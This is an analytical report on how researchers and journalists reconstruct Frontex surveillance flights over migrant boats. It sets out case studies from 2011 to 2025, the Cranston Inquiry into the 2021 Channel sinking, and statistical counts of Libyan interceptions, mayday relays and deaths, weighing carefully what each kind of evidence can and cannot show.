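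The research group Border Forensics, working with Human Rights Watch, first had to identify the aircraft that flew for Frontex, because the agency charters them from private companies and published no list. The group matched identification codes and call signs against those collected by Sea-Watch's air crews and several journalists. It then bought more than two years of flight data from ADS-B Exchange, a website that collects the positions aircraft broadcast by radio and, unlike other trackers, hides none of them. Patrol aircraft mostly fly regular search patterns, so a loop, U-turn or sharp corner suggests that the operators have gone to look at something. The group wrote software to detect these movements.

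Investigators next estimate the position of the migrants' boat, which broadcasts nothing. They use positions from phone calls, the boat's last known course and speed or, once its engine has stopped, the wind and currents. If an aircraft circled where the boat should have been at that hour, its operators probably saw the boat. Merchant ships broadcast their positions, so investigators can tell which ships were close enough to help and whether any changed course. Survivors' accounts, photographs from the quayside and leaked databases can show how the journey ended.

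These methods can often show that an aircraft probably saw a boat and that a patrol vessel later seized it, but it is much harder to show that the patrol vessel got the boat's position from the aircraft.

### The left-to-die boat, 2011

A rubber boat carrying 72 people left Tripoli on 26 March 2011, during NATO's military intervention in Libya. A small aircraft flew over it the next day. The passengers phoned Father Mussie Zerai, an Eritrean priest in Italy, and the news reached the rescue coordination centre in Rome. A military helicopter dropped water and biscuits and left. The boat then drifted for 14 days, and survivors said a military ship also came close without helping. The boat washed up in Libya, and only nine of the 72 survived, according to Forensic Architecture's *The Left-to-Die Boat*.

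Charles Heller and Lorenzo Pezzani, who later led the Border Forensics research on Frontex, reconstructed the drift. Richard Limeburner, an oceanographer at Woods Hole, modelled the boat's path from wind and current data. The map by Heller and Pezzani (2012) shows the path inside the area that NATO had announced it was monitoring. The team also laid the modelled position for 29 March over a satellite image from that day and found several ships nearby, which it identified as military. These ships were possible rescuers, but the image doesn't show whether anyone aboard them noticed the dinghy.

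The helicopter is stronger evidence because its crew dropped biscuits to the people on the boat and so must have seen them, but nobody has established whose helicopter it was. NATO said it had "no record of any NATO aircraft or ship" seeing or contacting the boat, according to Fox News' *Rights group blasts NATO, others over 63 migrants sea deaths*. That could be true if the crew was under national command or never filed a report. The same article reported that the Italian and Maltese centres had pinpointed the boat's position and sent nobody.

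A 2012 report for the Council of Europe asked NATO and its members to identify the helicopter and the ship. Two years later its rapporteur, the Dutch senator Tineke Strik, wrote in a follow-up report that the case still left "many questions unanswered" (Strik 2014). Campaigners used the reconstruction to file complaints in France, Spain, Italy and Belgium over the conduct of those countries' forces. The drift model could help to show which forces had been in the area, but identifying the crew that dropped the biscuits required military logs.

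### 30 July 2021: two boats and a drone

Frontex's Heron drone flew from Malta for more than 14 hours on 30 July 2021. At 05:20 GMT it turned sharply west and looped over one spot. Human Rights Watch and Border Forensics think its operators had found a wooden fishing boat with about 20 men aboard. The drone turned back at 07:05 and looped again at 08:00, where the boat would have been if it had gone north.

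At the time of the first loop, the charity ship *Sea-Watch 3* was 30 nautical miles to the south, taking 40 people off another boat. It then set out for Sicily, and nobody told its crew about the wooden fishing boat. At 12:28 they came upon it by chance, with the Libyan patrol boat *Ras Jadir* in pursuit. Sea-Watch's plane filmed the fishing boat motoring away. The Libyan crew launched a fast inflatable, caught the boat and took everyone aboard without giving out life jackets. The interception took place in Malta's search-and-rescue region.

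More than seven hours had passed since the first loop. *Sea-Watch 3* was busy for part of that time but was then heading in the right direction. Two oil tankers and a supply ship nearby did not change course either, which suggests that no one had asked them to help.

Frontex sent no mayday relay that day, in line with its high threshold for sending one. Human Rights Watch argues that the chase proves the Libyans were not carrying out a rescue, since the men were trying to get away. But a boat that can run from a patrol vessel is not obviously about to sink, so the chase makes Frontex's decision easier to defend. The Libyan crew's conduct is harder to justify. If the men weren't in danger, the crew had no rescue to perform, and according to Human Rights Watch it had no authority to enforce immigration law in international waters.

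There is weaker evidence that the drone led Libyan forces to a second boat, a rubber dinghy with about 120 people. At around 06:30, Alarm Phone, a volunteer hotline for people in trouble at sea, gave the Italian and Maltese centres the number of the dinghy's satellite phone. The passengers had stopped the engine to save fuel and were drifting near an oil platform, 90 kilometres from Libya. At 09:44 a man aboard told the hotline that the Libyan coastguard had just called to ask for their position. The drone did not loop over the dinghy's probable location until 12:03, more than two hours after the Libyans knew about the boat. Human Rights Watch thinks Italy or Malta may have given them the number. The drone might still have helped them find the dinghy. At 14:15 Sea-Watch's plane saw an empty, deflated rubber boat in the area, and a Libyan patrol boat, the *Zuwara*, later landed 121 people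 in Tripoli.

Leaked records make the drone's wider role more credible. A Frontex database lists five boats detected from the air that day, all of which Libyan forces intercepted. A classified EU document also lists five interceptions, at least three of them at positions close to unusual turns in the drone's track. However, the EU document puts the *Ras Jadir* back in Tripoli that night with 85 people from four boats, and none of the four locations matches the chase the *Sea-Watch 3* crew saw.

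The investigators also interviewed four men whom Libyan forces had caught that day. One of them, an Eritrean named Dawit, remembered an aircraft overhead when the sun was high and a ship arriving later in the afternoon. In Human Rights Watch's *EU's Drone Is Another Threat to Migrants and Refugees* (2022), he described spending almost two months in prison with his wife and young daughter until they paid $1,800. None of the four had been on the wooden boat or the dinghy. Judging by their descriptions, they were probably on four other boats that appear in no official list. Frontex refused to release its records of the day, and its photographs later became the subject of a lawsuit.

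### The Tareq Ben Zeyad militia, summer 2023

Tareq Ben Zeyad is an eastern Libyan militia led by Saddam Haftar, a son of the commander Khalifa Haftar. Its patrol vessel, also called *Tareq Ben Zeyad*, began intercepting migrant boats in May 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *Frontex and the pirate ship* combined aircraft and cargo-ship tracks with confidential EU documents, the crew's social media posts and interviews with seven people the militia had taken back to Libya.

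On 16 August a Frontex drone spotted a boat carrying a Syrian whom the investigation calls Bassel, and the agency sent the coordinates to Malta and Greece. Two days later the same drone was filming when the militia seized the boat. Bassel said the militiamen opened fire although there were women and children aboard. He said that in Benghazi they beat him, put him against a wall in a prison uniform and staged a mock execution.

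Frontex told the journalists that poor visibility had made "detailed observations" difficult on 18 August, and declined to say whether the militia had used its coordinates. Poor visibility might explain why an operator missed gunfire, but it can't explain why the boat went unrescued for two days after the first sighting. Malta and Greece both had the position by then. The journalists also found an entry in Frontex's system for 16 August, recording that Tripoli had passed the agency's coordinates to the militia and that this had led to an interception. The entry may concern another boat, but it shows that Frontex's information reached a crew that then used it, which the evidence for 30 July 2021 does not show.

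An earlier case doesn't fully support either side of the argument over mayday relays. On 26 July a Frontex plane sent a mayday relay, roughly as critics want the agency to do, for a boat that was overcrowded, far from shore and, as far as the plane's crew could see, without life-saving equipment. The *Tareq Ben Zeyad* answered within minutes. Frontex told the Italian, Maltese and Libyan centres only afterwards, and its plane had to leave after an hour. The militia took another six hours to arrive, though merchant ships were much closer, and then took the people back to Libya.

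Nora Markard, a professor of international law, told the journalists that Frontex should have made sure one of the merchant ships took over. Frontex has no power to order a ship to do so, but its crew could have called the nearest ship by name, and the coordination centres could have directed that ship to take over. If the merchant crews heard the relay, their masters also had a duty to respond. The journalists have a recording from 2 August of a pilot with a Maltese accent reading coordinates to the militia's vessel. The accent alone is weak evidence, but Malta's armed forces did not deny the incident, and a charity crew saw the vessel near those coordinates hours later.

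### The *Adriana* off Pylos, June 2023

The *Adriana* was a fishing trawler on its way from Libya to Italy with about 750 people aboard. It capsized off Pylos, Greece, shortly after 2 a.m. on 14 June 2023, and 104 people survived. Frontex first heard of it at about 11 a.m. Greek time the previous day, from a message in which Rome alerted the Greek coordination centre. A Frontex plane found it at 12:47, watched it for ten minutes and went to refuel. Frontex told the Greek and Italian authorities that the trawler was "heavily overcrowded" and moving slowly, with no life jackets in sight.

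At 17:53 Alarm Phone emailed Frontex and several authorities to say that people aboard were "very sick" and urgently asking for help. Frontex replied at 18:20 that it had passed this on to Greece. The Greek coastguard, however, said that the passengers had refused its help because they wanted to reach Italy, and that the trawler had kept a steady course. Two merchant ships brought supplies during the evening but took nobody off.

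Frontex says it offered Greece further help from the air and got no answer. Human Rights Watch's *Submission to The EU Ombudsman's inquiry* sets out the times that two groups of journalists gave for these offers. Solomon, a Greek investigative outlet, and its partners put the offers of a plane at 19:35 and 00:34, and the offer of the Heron drone at 00:52. *Der Spiegel* and its partners, using an internal Frontex memo, put the plane offers at 18:35 and 21:34, exactly one hour and three hours earlier. In summer, Warsaw is one hour behind Greece and UTC is three hours behind, so the two groups may have been describing the same messages in different time zones.

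If the later times are right, only the 19:35 offer clearly left enough time for a plane to reach the trawler well before it capsized. Greece used Frontex's drone that evening for another boat south of Crete, which the drone found at 22:50. That was a legitimate use of a scarce aircraft, but it doesn't explain why Greece didn't answer the offer of a plane.

Human Rights Watch thinks Frontex should have sent a mayday relay. EU rules for sea operations list seaworthiness, overcrowding, supplies and the presence of children among the signs of distress, and do not require a request for help. Frontex replied, as it usually does, that only coordination centres classify emergencies, and did not say whether it had considered a relay. A relay would have added little at midday, when the Greek authorities already knew about the trawler and could direct ships to it. The case for one was much stronger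 by evening, when there were reports of sick passengers and no rescue was under way.

A second plane might have filmed the trawler *Adriana* capsizing, though it could not have taken anyone off. A Greek coastguard vessel was beside the trawler at the time. Survivors say the vessel had tied a rope to the trawler and overturned it by towing, which the coastguard denies. The vessel had thermal cameras, but the coastguard says it has no video because the crew was concentrating on the rescue. That might explain the lack of video from the minutes after the capsize, but it is less convincing for the hours before, when no rescue was under way.

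### The shooting of 12 October 2025

Alarm Phone's *Stop the shootings at sea!* (2025) published a timeline of calls from a fishing boat in Malta's search-and-rescue region whose passengers said that a Libyan militia was shooting at them. Frontex's Fundamental Rights Office finished an internal report on the case on 29 May 2026, which Alarm Phone could then check its timeline against. Alarm Phone's *Stop The Shootings at Sea!* (2026) compared the report with flight data. All times in the table are Maltese.

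| Time | Alarm Phone's log | Frontex's report and flight data |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October | | Frontex's plane Eagle 3 finds the boat in the Libyan region; Frontex tells its Libyan contacts |
| 12 October, 10:00 | | Eagle 3 circles a point in the Maltese region |
| 13:20 | First call, with screams and a report of a "militia" | |
| 14:34 | Alarm Phone emails Malta and Rome | |
| 15:25 | Callers report three wounded and one dead | |
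| 17:21 | Callers say that the Libyan ship is ramming them | |
| 18:57–21:50 | | An observer, whose name Frontex blacked out, sees a patrol vessel circle the boat, approach at speed and seem to touch it |
| 20:30 | | Eagle 3 takes off again |
| 22:25–22:35 | Four calls to Malta's centre fail | Some time after 22:30, Malta asks Eagle 3 to warn the vessel about its "dangerous manoeuvres"; it moves 1.24 nautical miles away |
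| 13 October, 06:40 | Callers report a second death and a plane overhead | Eagle 3 is flying nearby |
| 08:18 | Eagle 3 sends a mayday relay | |
| 13:00 | Survivors land at Pozzallo in Sicily | |

The mayday came 19 hours after the first call. The Italian coastguard then rescued the people, so in this case Frontex's relay may have helped them reach Europe, though the warnings to Rome had started the previous afternoon. ECRE's *NGO report highlights fatal consequences of EU externalisation policies* notes that a second charity, Mediterranea, confirmed three injured people, one of them in a coma. Frontex's report lists three people with gunshot wounds, one of whom reportedly died. Alarm Phone has not been able to confirm any death. Sources also differ on the number aboard, with Alarm Phone estimating about 140 and the Malta Migration Archive (2026) giving 160.

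Alarm Phone concludes that Frontex led the militia to the boat. The flight data support part of this. At 10:00 Eagle 3 circled a point about 16 nautical miles south of the position the passengers gave for 13:30, a distance a slow fishing boat would cover in that time at four and a half knots. The later positions continue north at three to five knots, so the plane had very probably found the same boat. But the only alert to Libya recorded in the report is from the previous day, and nothing published shows that it reached the attackers, whom Alarm Phone identified from videos as the Tareq Ben Zeyad militia. The militia belongs to the eastern government, while Frontex's contacts were with the Tripoli side. Tripoli had passed coordinates to the militia in 2023, so the theory is plausible but unproven.

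The evidence about Malta is stronger. On 13 October a spokesperson for its armed forces said that aircraft had seen "no visible commotion" aboard and that nothing could confirm or deny a shooting. The aerial observations that Alarm Phone quotes do not mention gunfire, so Malta may have had no confirmation of shots. But a patrol vessel ramming a crowded boat is a commotion, and Malta itself had asked Eagle 3 to warn the vessel off. Malta told Frontex's investigators that this was not a search-and-rescue case and that its centre was not the competent authority. That position is hard to defend because the boat was in Malta's region and the callers were reporting gunshot wounds.

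The volunteers' log compared well with the internal report. They had recorded the ramming more than an hour before the first official observation of it. Without the report, though, they could not have known about the sighting on 11 October, the unnamed observer or Malta's request to the plane.

### What the Cranston Inquiry could see

In November 2021 an inflatable boat with at least 33 people aboard sank in the English Channel, and only two are known to have survived. Britain's Cranston Inquiry examined the coastguard's response. The inquiry had no power to compel witnesses or documents, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, and depended on cooperation, mostly from government bodies that ministers expected to take part. It still received thousands of pages and more than 70 witness statements, and it published coastguard logs and transcripts of calls.

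One of those logs, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Incident Log 505468* (2021), covers a surveillance flight due over the Dover Strait at half past midnight on 24 November. It records that staff called off the flight before launch because the weather at Southend Airport was outside safe limits. Flight-tracking data would have shown only that no plane was there, so an outsider could not have told whether officials had decided not to look, had no plane, or had cancelled because of bad weather.

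The Cranston Inquiry (2026) found that the coastguard had no ready plan for a cancelled flight. The coastguard sent a rescue helicopter, R163, to do the surveillance instead, which used up the helicopter's flying hours and left it unavailable for rescue in the morning. Without a plane, the coordinator in Dover could not see from the air how serious the situation was, which was partly why he broadcast a mayday relay at 02:27. A coordinator who believed that callers exaggerate, as many coastguard staff did, might have sent nothing in the same position.

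The helicopter's flight track alone could mislead an investigator into concluding that the crew had flown over people in the water and left them. The area they searched probably contained the swamped boat, but the coastguard had told them to look for several small boats and had not mentioned that anyone might be in the sea. The captain told the inquiry that knowing this "does change things". The crew flew lines 0.7 nautical miles apart, which suits boats of six to ten metres. A search for swimmers needs closer lines, and in the poor visibility that night the crew would have had to pass directly over a person to see them. Nobody at the coastguard had worked out a search plan or told the crew the sweep width, so the coastguard could not know whether the search had worked.

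The coordinator then mistook another boat for the missing one, and the search stopped. One survivor said about ten people were still alive that morning, and the inquiry found that a proper search in daylight would have saved more lives. The inquiry learned of the mistake by questioning the coordinator. Flight data, drift models and survivor interviews could not have revealed it, because he had made the identification in his head and not written it down.

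The inquiry did no better than outside investigators when another state held the records. The French warship *Flamant* was about 15 minutes from the boat when the mayday went out, and did not respond. The inquiry concluded that many, and possibly all, of those aboard would have lived if the ship had gone. But Sir Ross Cranston, who led the inquiry, explained in his closing statement that the Paris prosecutor had refused access to the French criminal file because of judicial secrecy. He therefore could not say why the ship stayed away.

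Dan O'Mahoney, a former Home Office official, told the inquiry that Britain now had aerial surveillance that works in bad weather, and that today the outcome "would have been different", according to The National's *Failures, mistakes and staffing cuts that led to deadliest English Channel crossing* (2026). A plane overhead at 2 a.m. might well have shown the coordinator that the boat was sinking. But better surveillance would not by itself have corrected the search instructions or the staffing. The Dover team had one fully qualified search-and-rescue officer that night, who worked twelve hours without a break. The government seems to accept that aerial footage has to reach the right person. Its interim response, UK Government's *Cranston Inquiry Report*, said that coordinators working remotely can now see the aircraft's video.

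### Ambiguous loops and missing boats

The Channel helicopter case is a reason to be cautious in interpreting every flight track in the Mediterranean cases. A drone may loop because its operator has seen a migrant boat, a fishing boat or a patch of foam. A single mission can produce dozens of contacts, none of them suspicious, and a crew might circle several. An investigator can't judge how strong the evidence from a loop is without knowing how often the drone loops over boats of no interest, and only Frontex's mission logs could show that. A loop is stronger evidence when a phone call or a witness independently places a migrant boat beneath it, as in the October 2025 shooting.

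The tracks also have gaps. Border Forensics warns that coverage is inconsistent because there are few receivers near the central Mediterranean. Alarm Phone suspects that the unnamed observer in October 2025 was a Maltese aircraft, or a Frontex one that tracking sites could not follow. A missing track is therefore weak evidence that no aircraft was watching.

Video would settle much of this, and it sometimes exists. In 2022 Frontex told one of its aircraft to stay over a boat while the Libyan coastguard took the people off, and the aircraft recorded coastguard crew members abusing them. The agency's Fundamental Rights Officer commended the decision as good practice because it preserved evidence. On 26 July 2023 the plane left after an hour, and at Pylos it left after ten minutes, so neither flight could film how the incident ended.

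The published cases are a poor sample because investigators can reconstruct only events that left traces. The wooden boat of 30 July 2021 is on record because a rescue ship happened to be sailing past. The passengers of October 2025 had a working phone and a hotline number. Sea-Watch, which keeps a list of violent incidents involving Libyan forces at sea, estimates that the real number is substantially higher than it has documented. Investigators also look mainly for interceptions and deaths. When a plane reports a boat and a coastguard ship brings everyone to Lampedusa, hardly anyone reconstructs the flight, so the published cases can't show how often that happens.

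## Statistics: do surveillance flights lead to rescue or to return?

Reconstructions of single cases can't show how often a sighting ends in a return. Four groups of researchers and journalists have therefore counted large numbers of boats in the central Mediterranean, and all four found that Libyan forces often take people off boats that Frontex aircraft have already seen. It is much harder to say how many of those people would have avoided interception if no aircraft had flown.

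### Four counts

Human Rights Watch and Border Forensics published their study in 2022, along with their reconstruction of 30 July 2021. According to Border Forensics' *Airborne Complicity*, they combined flight tracks with UN and Maltese figures on crossings and landings, a classified report from the EU's diplomatic service, and JORA, Frontex's incident database. They concluded that Libyan forces captured 32,400 people in 2021, almost a third of them (about 10,000, according to Human Rights Watch) because of information from Frontex flights.

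Frontex says its aircraft made 433 detections in the central Mediterranean that year, of boats carrying 22,696 people. If the 10,000 are among them, about 44% of the people Frontex saw from the air went back to Libya and some 12,700 did not. Border Forensics also says the database shows that the flights had "very little impact" on detecting boats that later landed in Italy and Malta. That is hard to reconcile with the Frontex figures, because many of the 12,700 probably reached Europe. The database may list the ship that picked them up as the one that found them. Others may have drowned, gone back to Tunisia, or returned to Libya on patrol boats that no official list includes.

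Lighthouse Reports' *Frontex in the Central Mediterranean* counted incidents rather than people. It covered 94 attempted crossings with at least partial data on date, time, coordinates and passenger numbers. Libyan forces intercepted the boat in 56 of them. In 20 of these cases, the team could prove that a Frontex aircraft was in the immediate vicinity, and in about a dozen cases Frontex was clearly the first to detect the boat. At least 91 people went missing in incidents where, according to Lighthouse Reports, Frontex was watching.

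Lighthouse Reports calls this sample representative, but also says it chose incidents for which it could get data. Those are more likely to be ones in which a plane was broadcasting its position or someone had phoned a charity. The published summary also lacks a comparison group, because it doesn't give the number of boats that had a Frontex aircraft nearby among the 38 that Libyan forces did not intercept. If 14 did, the proportion would be about the same as for the intercepted boats, and the figures would show no link between aircraft and interceptions.

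According to Site36, a website on security and surveillance, Liminal examined 319,000 JORA records and found 473 cases in which Frontex detected a boat before Libyan or Tunisian units intercepted it. Those interceptions returned more than 27,000 people to Libya or Tunisia between 2019 and 2023. The cases are recorded in JORA as "prevention of departures", which makes them easy to overlook. *Strategic Choices of Migrants and Smugglers in the Central Mediterranean Sea* (2022), an academic study of crossings, assumes that Frontex's incident records leave out interceptions altogether.

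The newest count comes from leaked files of the EU's naval operation Irini. *Refoulement des migrants vers la Libye* (Fayol and Harari, 2026), an investigation for the French magazine Revue21, used spreadsheets covering 6,969 incidents and 350,628 people between July 2019 and October 2024. Libyan forces took 61,118 people off 1,053 boats. The spreadsheets list Libyan forces as the rescuer and Frontex as the "first detection" for 452 of these boats (43%), which carried 23,499 of the people (38%).

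| Count | Period | Returned to | What counts as Frontex's involvement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch and Border Forensics | 2021 | Libya | Interception "thanks to" Frontex's aerial information | About 10,000 people |
| Lighthouse Reports | A selection of incidents | Libya | Aircraft in the immediate vicinity | 20 of 56 interceptions |
| Liminal | 2019–2023 | Libya and Tunisia | Frontex detected the boat before the interception | 473 boats, over 27,000 people |
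| Fayol and Harari | July 2019–October 2024 | Libya | Irini's files name Frontex as first to detect the boat | 452 boats, 23,499 people |

These totals overlap, so they can't be added together. Liminal's five-year period and the Irini files both include 2021. The first and third counts both rely on JORA, and Giovanna Reder worked on both projects, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent counts would be. The Irini files are the better check because officers of another EU body compiled them.

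Liminal's total is higher than Revue21's, although it covers a slightly shorter period, partly because it includes returns to Tunisia. Irini's files leave out many interceptions. They give a total of 61,118 people for more than five years, but Libyan forces returned almost that many in just two years, 32,400 in 2021 and 21,800 in 2024. The 23,499 is therefore probably a minimum. The 38% share may be too high, though, because European officers are most likely to miss the interceptions that no European aircraft saw.

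None of these methods alone justifies the word "facilitated", because none shows that the intercepting crew used Frontex's information. In 2021 FragDenStaat, a German freedom-of-information platform, published a reply from Frontex listing the JORA fields a requester had asked for. Those fields cover who detected a boat, who intercepted it and how many people died, but not whom Frontex told or when.

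The counts still make it very hard to describe these returns as rare accidents. If Frontex followed its usual practice of alerting the Libyan centre in most of the 452 cases, then in hundreds of cases Libyan officials had a boat's position before their forces intercepted it. These numbers are relevant to what Frontex knew, but they can't prove what happened to any one boat.

### 433 detections, 21 mayday relays

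Frontex told Human Rights Watch that its aircraft sent 21 mayday relays in the central Mediterranean between January 2020 and April 2022. The 433 detections all date from 2021, so the two figures cover different periods. The highest possible rate for 2021 comes from assuming that all 21 relays fell in that year:

21 ÷ 433 = 4.8%

If the relays were spread evenly over the 28 months, nine of them fell in 2021, and the rate was about 2%.

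Frontex sent no relay in at least 95% of the 2021 detections. Boats without a relay could still get help, because rescue centres can send ships themselves. Some may already have had a ship beside them, and others may have been sailing well enough that a relay would have pulled merchant ships away for little reason. The ratio also doesn't measure how many of the boats were in distress. Human Rights Watch considers any unseaworthy boat in open waters to be in distress, so it sees hundreds of missing relays, while Frontex applies a narrower test and sees few or none.

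Frontex staff told the inquiry behind the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Border and Coast Guard Agency (Frontex) complies* that the agency has no internal rules on relays. They said it sends one when its aircraft is the first to see a boat, there is grave and imminent danger, and the competent rescue centre has not been informed. Frontex also says it informs the centre immediately, so the last condition would hardly ever be met if staff applied it literally.

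Frontex still relays maydays in only a minority of cases, but relays have become much more common. Site36's *Frontex expands aerial surveillance* (2024) gives Frontex's figures for 2023, when it reported 1,204 crossings to the authorities and sent 191 maydays, or 16%. In 2025 it sent 222, about a quarter of that year's rescue-related sightings. The figure of under 5% that some critics still quote reflects its practice in 2021. These three percentages have different denominators, and the later ones may include sightings outside the central Mediterranean, so they do not form a clean trend. But different definitions alone can't explain a rise from 21 relays in 28 months to 222 in a single year.

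A list of mayday relays and how each case ended would show whether relays lead to different outcomes. Chiara Denaro requested one from Frontex in *List of Mayday Relay calls issued by Frontex aerial assets*, asking for the date, number of people, type of boat and place of landing for each relay. Frontex replied in March 2024 that the request was too broad and asked her for keywords. She pointed out that "mayday" was one and narrowed the request to one year. No list has appeared on the public request site.

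### Calm days

Human Rights Watch and Border Forensics also compared the hours that Frontex aircraft flew each day in 2021 and 2022 with the number of Libyan interceptions. The Libyan coastguard tended to intercept more boats on days with more flying. Human Rights Watch calls the correlation moderate, and Border Forensics calls it moderate to strong. Both say it is statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce it. They also found that interceptions and flight tracks clustered in the same areas.

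Weather could produce both results even if the flights had no effect. Suppose Libyan crews catch three of every eight boats that leave, whatever the aircraft do. On calm days, aircraft fly for 12 hours, eight boats leave and the crews catch three. On rough days, aircraft fly for four hours and one boat leaves, so the crews catch about one boat every three such days. Calm days would then have three times as much flying and eight times as many interceptions. Aircraft also patrol where boats usually go, so flight tracks and interceptions would cluster in the same places anyway.

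More boats at sea could also lead to more flight hours, because a drone that finds a boat may stay longer to watch it, and a call from passengers may bring an aircraft out.

The two organisations' published summaries mention no adjustment for weather or for the number of boats that left. Without those controls, the correlation can't support the claim Human Rights Watch made to the Ombudsman, that Libyan crews could not intercept as many boats without information from EU aircraft. The claim may still be true, and the reconstructed cases make it plausible. But the 2021 count implies that Libyan forces caught more than two thirds of the people they returned with no recorded help from Frontex. Without the flights, they would presumably have found some of the other 10,000 too. If they would have found half, the flights added 5,000 returns that year.

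Yearly totals don't show whether flights lead to rescue or return either. Frontex aircraft flew 1,396 hours over the central Mediterranean in 2018 and 2,869 in 2021, according to Human Rights Watch's *Frontex Delivers Cruelty from the Skies*. Flying has increased since then, with drone hours alone rising from 3,307 in 2023 to 4,993 in 2024, according to Site36's *Frontex significantly expands drone operations* (2025), though these include the drone on Crete. Yet Libyan forces intercepted a third fewer people in 2024 than in 2021. This doesn't show that flights prevent interceptions, since departures, smugglers' routes and Libyan politics all changed over those years.

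Researchers could separate the effect of flights from that of the weather by comparing days with and without flights that had similar waves, wind and daylight, and measuring the share of departing boats that Libyan crews caught. A better test would use days when an aircraft was grounded for a reason unrelated to conditions off Libya, such as an engine fault or a crosswind at the airport in Malta. If the crews caught a smaller share of boats on those days, the flights were probably helping them. Researchers could also compare the waters the Heron began to patrol after it arrived in Malta in 2021 with waters where surveillance stayed the same.

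Researchers could also follow individual boats if they had a list that did not depend on Frontex sightings. Alarm Phone's *Violent attacks do not stop boats from crossing the Central Med!* (2026) counts 762 boats that contacted the hotline from the central Mediterranean in 2025. Matching them against Frontex's complete sighting records would show whether boats that an aircraft saw ended up in Libya more often than boats it missed. The comparison would need care, because boats with a working phone aren't typical and Alarm Phone also passes their positions to rescue centres.

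### Deaths, and lives saved

Human Rights Watch says that Frontex's use of aircraft "has not had a meaningful impact on the death rate". Border Forensics reports that "there is no correlation between death rate and the flight time". Human Rights Watch's claim is an interpretation that goes further than this statistical result.

Waves also affect this comparison. *Political and environmental risks influence migration and human smuggling across the Mediterranean* found that the daily death rate rises substantially once waves pass 1.5 metres, which is dangerous for most rubber boats, and that the previous day's waves matter as well. Aircraft also fly less in bad weather. Before the Crotone shipwreck of February 2023, in which about 100 people died, a Frontex plane saw the boat but had to turn back because of strong winds. Weather alone should therefore make flights appear to save lives, because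 aircraft fly less on days when the death rate is higher. Border Forensics found no such pattern, which counts somewhat against Frontex.

Other biases could hide a real benefit. Aircraft may stay longer over sinking boats, and a crew that films a shipwreck adds deaths to the record that nobody would otherwise have counted. The number of deaths also varies widely between incidents. One shipwreck on 18 April 2015 killed 1,022 people, while 35% of recorded fatal incidents involved one death. Two years of data could therefore easily be too little to detect a moderate effect.

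*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) estimates how many deaths go unrecorded. It sorts the sources behind the UN migration agency's records into four groups (international organisations, governments, charities and the media) and uses the overlap between their lists. If one list has 100 shipwrecks, another has 60 and 30 are on both, the second list contains 30% of the first. If it also contains 30% of all shipwrecks, there were 200, and the two lists together missed 70. The paper uses a more flexible version of this method because journalists often copy from officials and larger shipwrecks are easier to notice.

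The UN agency's records contain 25,712 deaths in 1,562 incidents between 2014 and 2025. Zens and Sigman estimate that between 31,922 and 41,413 people died, so the records probably include 62% to 81% of all deaths. The estimated chance that a fatal incident enters the records stayed fairly stable, even as surveillance grew. Governments were a source for only 11% of the recorded incidents, which is low for the authorities with the most aircraft over the area, though the agency may not note every source.

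The death rate also depends on who counts as having attempted the crossing. Alarm Phone cites 1,314 deaths and about 66,200 arrivals in Italy from Libya and Tunisia in 2025. Dividing deaths by arrivals plus deaths gives a rate of 1.9%. Adding the 27,000 people whom Libyan forces intercepted to the denominator lowers the rate to 1.4%, although the number of deaths is the same. The second calculation counts people taken to detention centres as having survived the crossing, so an aircraft that led only to more interceptions could appear to make the route safer. Zens and Sigman, who estimate a risk of up to 3.5% per attempt, describe reliable data on interceptions as "virtually nonexistent".

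Frontex's claim to have saved lives has the same weakness as the claim that it caused 10,000 returns. An article in Europe Diplomatic Magazine, much of it in the same words as Frontex's own web page, says that the agency's aircraft helped to rescue 24,000 people in 2022. That figure counts people picked up after an aircraft had seen them, so it doesn't show how many would have died otherwise. If they had faced the highest average risk in Zens and Sigman's estimates, about 840 would have died. At five times that risk, about 4,200 would have. Saving even 840 people in a year would be a strong argument for the flights.

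The 24,000 may also include people whom Libyan forces took back. The figure is close to the 22,696 people aboard all the boats that Frontex saw in the central Mediterranean in 2021, and Irini's officers listed Libyan interceptions in a column headed "rescues". Frontex could settle this by publishing where the 24,000 landed. Still, Human Rights Watch itself told the Ombudsman that there was "no doubt" that the flights save people in some circumstances.

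Academic studies of deaths on this route have mostly examined rescue ships and policies, not aircraft. *Search-and-rescue in the Central Mediterranean Route does not induce migration* (2023) compares periods between 2010 and 2020. Deaths per thousand attempted crossings were lower and less volatile while state and private rescue ships were operating than before or afterwards, when Libyan forces took over more of the sea. *#Portichiusi* (Cantarella, 2019) uses daily data for three Mediterranean routes and controls for the state of the sea, as a study of aircraft should also do. After Italy introduced policies to deter rescue, deaths in the central Mediterranean were more than four a day higher than the model predicted without them. That is about 1,460 a year, more than the whole recorded toll for 2025, so it can't be a rise in the raw total and depends heavily on the model.

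Economists have also argued that rescue can have unintended harms. In *Migrants at Sea*, Deiana, Maheshri and Mastrobuoni use rapid changes in crossing conditions to isolate the effect of rescue operations. Like the officials who said that rescue ships encourage departures, they reason that a safer journey may attract more people. Smugglers may also save money by using flimsier boats, they argue, so the effect on total deaths is uncertain. The same could happen with aircraft if smugglers expected a sighting to bring a rescue ship. If they expected a Libyan patrol boat instead, they might choose longer routes or leave at night.

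Evidence from the Channel also suggests that more surveillance does not guarantee fewer deaths. Border Forensics' *A digital counter-forensic investigation of the human cost* found that fatal incidents rose sharply from the summer of 2023, although fewer people were arriving in Britain and both aerial surveillance and rescue capacity had increased. The additional deaths happened closer to the French shore, and a plane over the strait can do little about a dangerous launch from a beach. Border Forensics blames British policy and the money Britain gave France to prevent departures.

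## Internal documents: what agencies record and what they release

Frontex could answer many questions that the counts leave open, because its staff know whom they alerted, when, and what they said. Some of its files have leaked, and it has released others to journalists, charities and members of the European Parliament. These files are better evidence of what the agency knew than a flight track is, but outsiders rarely get the complete file on one boat.

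### What a flight leaves behind

A patrol can produce video, a flight track, emails, phone messages and database entries. If staff suspect that someone's rights were violated, they should also file a serious incident report, which the Fundamental Rights Officer investigates.

| Record | Who has it | What limits it as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Frontex and the national authorities that receive the stream | Ends when the aircraft leaves; Frontex seldom releases it |
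| Flight track | Frontex; public tracking websites | The public tracks have gaps |
| Emails to rescue centres | Frontex and each centre | EU access rules cover only Frontex's copies |
| Phone messages | The officers who sent or received them | Outsiders know of them mainly from screenshots |
| Radio calls, including maydays | Any ship or aircraft that happened to record them | Frontex makes no recording |
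| Entries in JORA, the incident database | Frontex | No known field for whom Frontex alerted |
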